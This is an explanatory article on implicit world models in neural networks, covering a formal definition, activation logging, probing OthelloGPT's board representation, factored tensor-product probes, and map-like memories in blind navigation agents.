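# Implicit World Models in Neural Networks: Finding, Testing and Predicting Them from Activations and Behaviour

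## What an implicit world model is, and what can be recorded from a network

An implicit world model is a neural network's internal representation of the situation behind its data. It forms during training, without anyone designing a component to hold it. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers using many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a much-studied case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small network, OthelloGPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists gave only the square of each move, not the board or the rule for turning over the opponent's discs. Yet for nearly every square, the numbers inside the trained network encoded whether it was empty, black or white.

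The contents of the board at one moment are a world state. The rule for how a move changes the board, by adding one disc and flipping others, is a transition rule. A network might represent the world state without computing anything like the transition rule.

The network might instead represent neither the board nor the rules, and predict moves from surface statistics, meaning many correlations between moves. The two kinds of network are hard to tell apart on familiar games, but they should differ on out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the training data. Correlations that held in the training games may fail there, whereas a correct representation of the board and rules still yields legal moves.

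### Explicit and implicit world models

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, "world model" usually means something that engineers build on purpose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the usual formulation. The environment has a state s(t) at time t, the agent takes an action a(t), and within a given environment the next state follows a probability distribution:

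s(t+1) ~ p( · | s(t), a(t))

The agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which may show only part of the state. An explicit world model is a component that approximates this distribution, and the agent uses it to simulate actions before taking them.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes two such systems. In Dreamer, an encoder compresses each observation into a latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from a running summary of past states and actions, and a decoder turns latent states back into observations. Training pushes the predicted latent state towards the one the encoder infers once the real observation arrives. The agent can then practise on sequences of predicted states. MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, has no decoder. Its dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns the next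 latent state and the expected reward. A tree search applies this function repeatedly to compare lines of play. In both systems, an engineer can identify the transition rule, run it separately and measure its errors.

A language model has no such component. It is trained first and longest to predict the next word or word fragment. In Oh's account, whatever it encodes about the world lies in the geometry of its internal representations, where similar situations sit close together and incompatible ones sit apart. Oh adds that implicit models reason by inference over these representations, while explicit ones run a simulation. This describes the paradigm in general, and a particular network without a designed simulator could still compute something that works like one.

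*Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) instead reserves "explicit" for hand-written simulators and applies "implicit" to any learned dynamics, which would make Dreamer and MuZero implicit. Oh's distinction is more useful for finding a world model inside a network, because researchers know where to look when the model is a designed component. However, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that even a network built as a world model, and good at predicting what comes next, need not contain a readable representation of the world's state.

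### From Craik to language models

The idea is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives. Craik also thought that nervous systems and calculating machines could both model events, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) recounts. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman wrote of cognitive maps, which *Business World Model* (2026) describes as reusable representations that support inference and planning.

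Neuroscientists later found cells that fit the description. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues reported grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many places that form a regular lattice. Both teams recorded neural activity, noted where the rat was, and looked for a function from the activity to the location. Researchers studying artificial networks use much the same method, but they can also record every unit and repeat a run exactly.

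In a 1970 theorem, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this applied to neural networks, good performance alone would establish that a model was there. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that it applies, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Early AI research used explicit world models. The program SHRDLU, from the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a tabletop using a handcrafted model. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model." In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learned models, using recurrent networks to predict an environment's behaviour. Researchers later found implicit models that had formed as by-products of training for other tasks.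 In 2023, for example, Wijmans and colleagues reported that blind navigation agents with no explicit world model had formed something like maps in their memories.

Large language models led to a public dispute over whether a network learns a world model as a by-product of training. Melanie Mitchell sets out the positions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network which learns to predict text accurately is learning a world model, because text is a projection of the world. Others attribute the models' abilities to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. In 2025, Quanta Magazine favoured the view that the models learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of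 thumb that do not add up to a consistent whole. But a network can have both a world model and heuristics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite evidence that OthelloGPT represents the board internally and also relies on brittle heuristics when it predicts moves.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In OthelloGPT, it is one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are already filled when the game begins. A table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in OthelloGPT). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (eight in OthelloGPT). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a multilayer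 perceptron (MLP), which uses simple units called neurons to process each position separately. An activation is any number the network computes as it processes an input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Each layer adds its output to the running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a linear map turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

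No single coordinate of the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for feature directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this square holds a black disc", and its direction is the vector along which the residual stream shifts when the property is present. The dot product of the stream with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

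*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes features interfere with one another. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Three directions fit at 120 degrees to one another, but each active feature then lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. The interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at the same time.

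A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such overlapping features. It is a second model that learns, without labels, to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In the notation of the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, an encoder computes feature strengths f(x) = σ(W x + b) from the activations x, where σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from the remaining features. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and, in one common version, the total strength of the features.

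Researchers disagree about how much of this untangling is necessary. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. All three results concern neurons and do not identify a preferred set of coordinates for the residual stream, where researchers are still searching for directions.

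### Activation logs and behavioural traces

A researcher can save two kinds of record from a running network. A behavioural trace holds the network's inputs and its outputs or actions, such as the moves so far in a game and the move it predicts, or a prompt and the reply. An activation log holds the numbers the network computes internally, indexed by layer and position. Anyone who can query the network can collect a trace, but collecting a log requires access to the weights, or at least to the machine that runs them.

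TransformerLens, an open-source library, makes logging routine by placing named hook points throughout a model. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a stage that normally passes its input through unchanged. A researcher can attach a function that records the activations at that point, or one that intervenes by altering them. To log one OthelloGPT game, the researcher feeds in the moves, runs the network once, and stores the residual stream at every layer and position under the name of its hook point. An ordinary Othello program then replays the same moves and records the true board after each one, which provides labels for the stored activations.

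A log of OthelloGPT's residual stream takes up about 1 MB per full game. A full game has 60 moves, and the network predicts the next move after each of the first 59. With 8 layers, 59 positions and 512 numbers at each position in each layer, one game produces 8 × 59 × 512 = 241,664 values, or 966,656 bytes at 4 bytes per value. The moves fit in 60 bytes, so the log is about 16,000 times larger than the input. Logging all 20 million games in the larger of OthelloGPT's two training sets would take about 19 terabytes. MLP layers typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a log of the neurons would be about four times as large.

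Recording activations from large models can produce so much data that storing it becomes an engineering problem. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to build Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 language models. The successor for Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025) involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

Researchers also use recording tools differently for explicit and implicit world models. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, a library for explicit models that stores each activation by component and time step. Because these models have a transition function, a researcher can run them forward without new observations and record the predicted future, or replay a recorded episode with one activation changed and see how the prediction shifts. OthelloGPT has no such function to call.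 A researcher can record the activations in its eight layers at each move, but then has to establish whether any of them represent the board or an update to it.

### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg defined "world model" because they had watched heated arguments in which it was unclear what the two sides disagreed about. They want the term to describe a network's internals, and they do not accept perfect performance as sufficient evidence. For example, a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but saying that the table has a model of the game would be unhelpful.

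The definition starts from a world W, which can be anything from a living room to a pair of numbers. An observation function α turns the world into input data X. The network is a function f from X to outputs Y. One cuts the network at some intermediate point, so that f = f₂∘f₁: the first part, f₁, computes activations Z from the input, and the second part, f₂, computes the output from Z. (The sign ∘ means "after", so f₁ runs first.) The activations contain a world model M if there is a readout function g from Z to M and a modelling function φ from W to M such that

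φ = g∘f₁∘α

We can picture this as a rectangle with X and Z at the top corners, W below X, and M below Z. Arrows run from X to Z and on to Y along the top, α points up from W to X, g points down from Z to M, and φ runs along the bottom from W to M. The equation requires the two routes from W to M to give the same result, whether we describe the world directly (φ) or observe it (α), run the first part of the network, and read the activations (g).

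They use a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner as an illustration and also discuss a real case, the "sentiment neuron". Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative.

| Symbol | Robot vacuum cleaner | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | The real living room | Reviewers and their emotions |
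| α, observation | The robot's camera | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X, input | Camera images | Review text |
| Z, activations | Internal state of the control network | Activations of the neurons |
| Y, output | Motor commands | Next character |
| M, world model | The robot's state on a floor plan | The writer's sentiment |
| g, readout | A simple function from activations to the floor plan | The value of one neuron |
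| φ, modelling function | A person locating the robot on the plan | A person labelling the sentiment |

We could check the equation for the vacuum cleaner by measuring the robot's position with a tape measure, recording the activations there, applying g to them, and comparing the result with the measured position. A real network can't be expected to match exactly, so the paper requires only a good approximation.

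As it stands, the equation is too easy to satisfy. For any g, we could define φ to match its output, and every network would contain a world model. So both functions must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. An arbitrarily complicated g might compute the model itself. If the robot's activations were just a copy of the camera image, a powerful enough g could still recognise the furniture and work out the robot's position. That would show that the image contains enough information to locate the robot, but it would tell us almost nothing about the network. In practice, g is usually linear, reads off a single neuron, or is a very small network. The modelling function φ must also be simple, so that M is meaningful. Where W has no mathematical description, as with a living room, the definition allows functions that a person can describe and apply, a class the paper concedes is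 vague.

Three further conditions rule out cases that satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads the same M straight from the input X. If a ceiling camera shows a robot as a bright dot on a dark floor, the robot's coordinates are a weighted sum of the pixel values, so a linear readout can find them before the network has computed anything. If the camera is mounted on the robot instead, no such sum exists, and a linear readout that succeeds on the activations is evidence that the network computed the coordinates. The condition is harder to meet than it looks. When a network receives successive positions of a pendulum, for example, a linear readout can get the speed from the difference between two inputs. By the same reasoning, according to the paper, the linear maps of geography found in language models need more work before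 they can be called learned, because word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear version.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function reads M from the output Y. If engineers had trained the vacuum cleaner to report its coordinates, we would expect to find those coordinates a few layers before the output, and the world model would not be emergent. The coordinates cannot be read from motor commands in the same way, because the same command ("both wheels forward") occurs all over the room. Here, "emergent" does not imply that the ability appeared suddenly during training.

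The *causal* condition requires that the rest of the network use M. Activations have so many dimensions that a linear readout may pick out some fact about the world that f₂ ignores. A model is causally complete if M alone determines the output, which the authors think unlikely outside small synthetic tasks. The ordinary causal condition requires only that M determine some simplified aspect of the output, A, and that A vary. For the robot vacuum cleaner, A is the robot's motion. One could test the condition by altering the activations until g's output indicates a wall straight ahead, while the camera shows open floor, and seeing whether the robot turns. In a similar experiment, Radford and colleagues found that the network generated negative text when they fixed the sentiment neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron did not determine the next character, so that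 model is causal but not causally complete.

In a transformer, Z has to include the residual stream at every position for a given layer, because information left out at one position can still reach the output through attention. Later layers may also rebuild what an edit removed, so a researcher who can read a world model from one layer may have to edit several to control it. In general-purpose systems, a world model may hold only for some worlds. For example, a language model may track objects in one type of story and show no sign of doing so elsewhere. The authors call this a local world model and speculate that it is the most one can hope to find in such systems.

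### States without transition rules

The definition covers world states and deliberately leaves out transition rules. A vacuum cleaner could meet every condition above with activations that encode its position, without computing where it would be after rolling forward for a second. Mitchell describes a scale, due to the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that runs from a lookup table of memorised answers, through a map and an orrery, to a simulator. The map shows how the planets are arranged, the orrery is a clockwork device that shows how they move, and the simulator can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place their definition at the level of the map, and name a joint account of states, actions and results as the important extension still to make.

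Much of the field defines a world model by that extension alone. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) says that a world model at its core predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so a network that represents only a state has no world model. Other researchers define a world model by behaviour, and test whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single underlying world. *Beyond World Models* (2025) considers a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which networks reproduce the causal processes that generated their data. Zhu's definition is broader, and includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Some researchers prefer to study modelling as something a network does, rather than look for a model that it has.

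These differences determine what counts as a positive result. The tic-tac-toe lookup table passes a behavioural test but does not meet the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A network whose activations encode a perfectly readable board could meet their definition and still predict illegal moves, if its later layers used the board poorly.

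## Reading a world state out of recorded activations

The activations recorded from OthelloGPT are unlabelled numbers. To check whether they encode the board, a researcher needs the readout function g from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, and usually gets one by training a probe. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes probing in language processing, where researchers train a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. A probe for a world model predicts a fact about the world state instead.

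### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether OthelloGPT represents the contents of square E3, which can be empty, black or white. We record the residual stream after one chosen layer for many games, and label each saved vector with the true contents of E3 at that move. We then train a small classifier on some of the labelled vectors, often 80%, and measure how often it is wrong on the rest. OthelloGPT's weights stay fixed throughout.

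The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

p(x) = softmax(W x)

Here x is the saved vector and W is a table of weights with one row of 512 numbers for each of the 3 labels. The dot product of x with each row is that label's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, a saved vector is x = (2, 1), and the rows of W are (−1, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for black and (1, −1) for white. The scores are then −2, 3 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.01, 0.88 and 0.12, so the probe predicts black. Training penalises the probe by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, which is 0.13 if the square is black and 2.13 if it is white, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

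A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

A probe with a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can detect combinations of activations that no single direction captures. Like any complicated readout, though, it may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

We repeat the procedure for all 64 squares, which gives 192 rows of weights for each layer. We then compare the error rates with two baselines. The first is always answering "empty", which is wrong about 53% of the time, because an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty over the 59 positions of a full game. The second is a probe fitted to the same architecture with random weights. This baseline is more demanding because even an untrained network's activations contain some information about the moves that a probe can use.

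### OthelloGPT's board

Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT separately on two sets of games. The championship set came from two online archives of 7,605 and 132,921 games, and they used 80% of these for training. The synthetic set had 20 million training games of random legal moves, so it contained no strategy.

On new games, the synthetic network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test whether the synthetic network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. On move sequences absent from its training data, this copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

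They then fitted probes for empty, black and white at each of the eight layers. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Synthetic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, and they may have been detecting mainly which squares were occupied. A classifier that identified every occupied square but guessed colours at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 27% of the board, which is close to the error rate of the probes on the untrained network. Occupancy is easy to decode because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the input. Li and colleagues note that occupancy is a linear function of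 the input, so by the earlier definition it does not count as *learned*. The colour of a disc is a much better test, since any later move may flip it.

The nonlinear probes recovered the colours, but only from the trained networks. In the synthetic network, the error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth, whose output goes directly into the move prediction. The extra power of the probe cannot by itself account for the 1.7%, because the probe's hidden layer improved the best error rate on the untrained network by only slightly more than one percentage point. Chance cannot account for it either, because the error rates had standard deviations of 0.1 percentage points or less over 100 repetitions with different random seeds.

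Li and colleagues also grouped the test cases by how long a square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had changed some time ago, and worse on those that had changed very recently or long ago. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network is uncertain for a while before it updates a square, and that it gradually loses information about old states.

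Li and colleagues randomly split individual pairs of activations and labels into training and test sets, which could have inflated their results. A test position could come from the same game as a training position one move earlier, with almost the same board. Later researchers tested their own probes on separate games and reached even higher accuracies, so this overlap does not explain the finding.

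### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probes' weak performance that the network's representation of the board was fundamentally nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached a different conclusion by changing the labels. Using the same synthetic network, they classified each square as empty, mine or yours, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is.

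With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. In the same comparison, linear probes for black and white reached at most 75.0%, and nonlinear ones reached at most 98.7%. A baseline that chose the most common colour for each square at each move, without using the network, got 61.8%.

To see why the labels matter, suppose the residual stream contains two numbers, m and t. For a given disc, m is +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The value of t is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is.

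| m | t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | Black |
| +1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | +1 | White |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read m. A linear probe for "black" needs weights a, b and c such that am + bt + c is high in the first two rows and low in the last two. No such weights exist, because the scores in each pair of rows add up to 2c, so the average score is the same for both colours. A probe with one hidden layer can separate them, since ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) equals 2 for both kinds of black disc and 0 for both kinds of white disc. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues may well have learned something like this, in which case they were combining two simple linear features and the nonlinearity was in the probe.

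In hindsight, the relative labels are the natural ones, because OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each. A network that represents the board as mine and yours can use one set of computations for every turn, whereas with black and white it would need two. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. The poor linear result was correct for black and white labels, but it was mistakenly taken to describe how the network represents the board.

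They add that even the distinction between linear and nonlinear depends on the choice of variable. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one neuron holds the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the network needs for Newton's law.

Later work has reproduced the linear result. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at three consecutive late layers on 1,000 held-out games. It excludes the first move of every game, where the activation vector's norm is about 300, compared with about 23 elsewhere. Anyone fitting a probe to raw logs has to check for such outliers first.

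*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board. For each square, a probe has three rows but only two useful directions, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The experiment removed those two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, about chance for three labels. If the residual stream had held another linear copy elsewhere, the new probe should have found it.

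Probes can also recover other variables from the same network's activations. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Because most discs do not flip on a given move, a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore reported the F1 score, which combines the share of "flipped" predictions that are correct with the share of actual flips that the probe detects. The score rose from 75 at the earliest layer to 97 at the sixth. This suggests that the network represents some information about changes to the board as well as its state, though that falls well short of a transition rule.

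Researchers can also see where information arrives by probing at successive points in the network. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% immediately after it, once the current position had received information about earlier moves. Accuracy on the full board fell towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network had trouble computing late boards or could by then find a legal move without computing complete ones.

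Relative labels may not work better for every game, so the choice needs to be tested. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes linear probes for chess-playing networks that label pieces by absolute colour, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. These probes were about as accurate as earlier chess probes with relative labels, and sometimes more accurate. Some of them were part of the network's training, which could have encouraged it to represent absolute colours. Chess pieces also never change colour, so it may matter less which description a chess network uses.

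### Seven language models on the same game

All of these results come from small networks with a single architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same two sets of games. The largest had about 7 billion parameters. They tested versions with and without pretraining on ordinary text. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining did not help much and often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the outputs were wrong, even with all the data.

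Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of fitting board probes. They object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and that a set of separate classifiers reveals little about how the information is arranged as a whole. If F₁ and F₂ contain the final-layer activations of two models on the same positions, the goal is to find a linear map W that makes W F₁ as close as possible to F₂. In one version, they fit W to matching positions from 1,000 games. The other version uses no matching pairs. A second network is trained to classify which model a vector came from, and W is adjusted until that network can no longer distinguish the two models.

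After alignment, the average cosine similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. Cosine similarity is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction and 0% when they are at right angles. Yuan and Søgaard also looked at the vectors that the models use for individual squares. In the cases they show, the vector closest to that of the predicted move belonged to a neighbouring square.

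They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, which seems too generous. The models in the similarity comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that size the synthetic-data versions still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Models that break the rules so often probably do not share an accurate board. Two models' activations could also be similar because both encode the move number and the most recent moves. The study does establish that very different architectures can learn to play legally from move lists alone, and that their activations have a lot in common. A mine/yours probe on each of the seven models, fitted after full training, would test more directly whether they represent the board.

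### Factoring the board into squares and colours

The complaint about arrangement is fair, though. A linear probe for OthelloGPT has 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label. The probe doesn't record that "E3 is mine" and "E3 is yours" are about the same square, or that "E3 is mine" and "F4 is mine" share a colour. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that has to express these relations.

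The idea comes from a 1990 proposal by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky for storing structured information in vectors. Each square s gets a vector r(s), and each label c gets a vector f(c). (They call the labels "colours", although one of them is "empty".) To store the fact that square s has colour c, we multiply every entry of r(s) by every entry of f(c), which gives a table of numbers called the outer product. The tables for all the squares are then added together into one binding matrix B:

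B = Σ r(s) f(c)ᵀ, summed over all 64 squares, with c the actual colour of each square

The score for any square and colour comes from multiplying B by the two vectors again:

score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)

Suppose a board has only two squares, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the colour vectors are (1, 1) for mine, (1, −1) for yours and (−2, 0) for empty. If the first square is mine and the second is empty, then B has the rows (1, 1) and (−2, 0). Multiplying B by the first square's vector gives the first row, (1, 1). Its dot products with the three colour vectors are 2 for mine, 0 for yours and −2 for empty, so the probe correctly classifies the square as mine. The second row gives −2, −2 and 4, so the probe classifies the second square as empty, which is also correct.

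On the real network, the probe learns a linear map from the residual stream to B, together with the vectors for the squares and colours. Training adjusts all three until the scores match the true board. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 dimensions per square vector and 2 per colour vector, which takes 56,582 parameters, or 57.5% of the 98,304 in the linear probes. One dimension per colour was not enough. Of the two it used, the first separates empty from occupied squares, and the second separates mine from yours.

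Lee and colleagues tested whether the factored probe could be smaller simply because the 192 directions are redundant. They compressed the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that ignores squares and colours. With as many parameters as the factored probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate. They needed about one and a half times as many to get back to 99%, so splitting the directions into squares and colours captures real structure in them.

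Multiplying out the parts of the factored probe gives one direction for each square and colour, and these directions closely match the original linear probes, which were trained independently. With 64 dimensions per square vector, the match is almost perfect but uninformative, because every square can have its own dimension and the factored form is just another way of writing the same weights. The match is still close with fewer than 64 dimensions, when the square vectors have to overlap, as features do in superposition.

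The vectors for the squares reflected the layout of the board, although the probe was given no information about which squares are adjacent. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours in the vector space were neighbours on the board, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal. Some of this structure could have come from the games, since nearby squares tend to have related contents. To test this, Lee and colleagues kept the same boards but replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and colour. They then measured how much of the variation in similarity between square vectors could be predicted from the number of rows and columns between the squares.

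| Source of the probe's input | Variation explained by distance on the board |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 54% |
| Random vectors, boards from real games | 24% |
| Boards with colours assigned at random | 3% |

The statistics of real boards therefore produce some of the geometry, and OthelloGPT's activations add to it. Lee and colleagues claim only that OthelloGPT's board directions can be factored this way, not that the network computes tensor products or keeps squares and colours in separate places. The method also requires knowing the structure beforehand. A second version of the probe, with separate vectors for rows and columns, was accurate too, so a good fit does not show that a factorisation is the only correct one.

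### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A network trained on Othello only has to track the pieces on a fixed board, but an agent in an unfamiliar building also has to discover the layout. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied whether an agent that learns only to reach a goal also stores a map. They deliberately gave the agent no camera or touch sensor. At each step it received the coordinates of the goal, its own position and heading relative to where it had started, and its previous action. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop.

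The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Its memory was a vector of 3,072 numbers, and it had no component designed to hold a map. It was trained for about 2 billion steps in simulated copies of 483 real buildings, with rewards for progress towards the goal. The tests used 18 other buildings, so any knowledge of their layout had to come from the current episode.

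The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Wijmans and colleagues measured its efficiency with SPL, which gives zero for a failure and otherwise divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken. The agent scored 62.9%. A hand-written strategy that headed for the goal and followed walls around obstacles scored 46.0%, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn at each wall. The agent almost never succeeded without memory, and its performance improved as its memory covered more steps, up to about 1,000.

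A linear probe showed that the agent's memory recorded collisions. The agent had no collision sensor, but it could in principle notice when a forward move took it less far than usual. The probe was 98% accurate at identifying from the memory alone whether the last action had ended in a collision, where guessing would be 50% accurate. It still reached 96% using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

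To look for a map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a larger, nonlinear decoder to predict a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. The floor plan was a grid of 96 by 96 cells, each marked free or blocked. They scored only predictions within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been, using intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover together. The decoder averaged 32.5%. When they instead used the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same paths, the average was 12.5%.

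These plans are rough, and some of what they contain comes from the decoder. For example, if an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, because it had learned from other buildings that corridors are common. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs such general knowledge to fill in places the agent never visited. The comparison with the untrained agent still indicates that training had put spatial information into the memory.

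Their other test used behaviour instead of a floor plan. After the first agent had reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second blind agent and placed that agent at the original starting point. The second agent had already learned in other buildings to navigate with a memory copied this way. It reached an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The best agents with a camera and a depth sensor scored about 84% on the original task.

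Part of that improvement came from easier episodes, because the second agent was tested only on those the first had completed, which removes the hardest cases. A better comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained agent. These two controls did equally well, and the second agent with the trained agent's memory outperformed both by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success rate.

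The second agent gained this advantage by taking shortcuts. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any stretch that roughly formed a loop. The first agent made at least one detour in 62% of the episodes, and the detours averaged 101 steps. The second agent tended to skip them, and it also crossed floor that the first agent had never touched, for instance by cutting diagonally across a room. In episodes where the first agent's route was inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on that route. The memory was just as useful for returning from the goal to the start. A stored list of moves would have sent the second agent along the same detours, so the memory must hold something more like a map.

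This map appears to lose places that turned out not to matter for reaching the goal, which partly explains why the agent's successor skips them. Decoders trained to recover the agent's past positions from its memory made larger errors for positions on detours. Over distances of up to about 5 metres, a second agent trained to navigate without a position sensor often reached the goal using only the copied memory and its own previous actions.

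The second agent works much like a very large nonlinear probe, because it learned to extract what it needed from the first agent's memory. Its success shows that the memory contained the information, but is weaker evidence that the first agent used that information to navigate.

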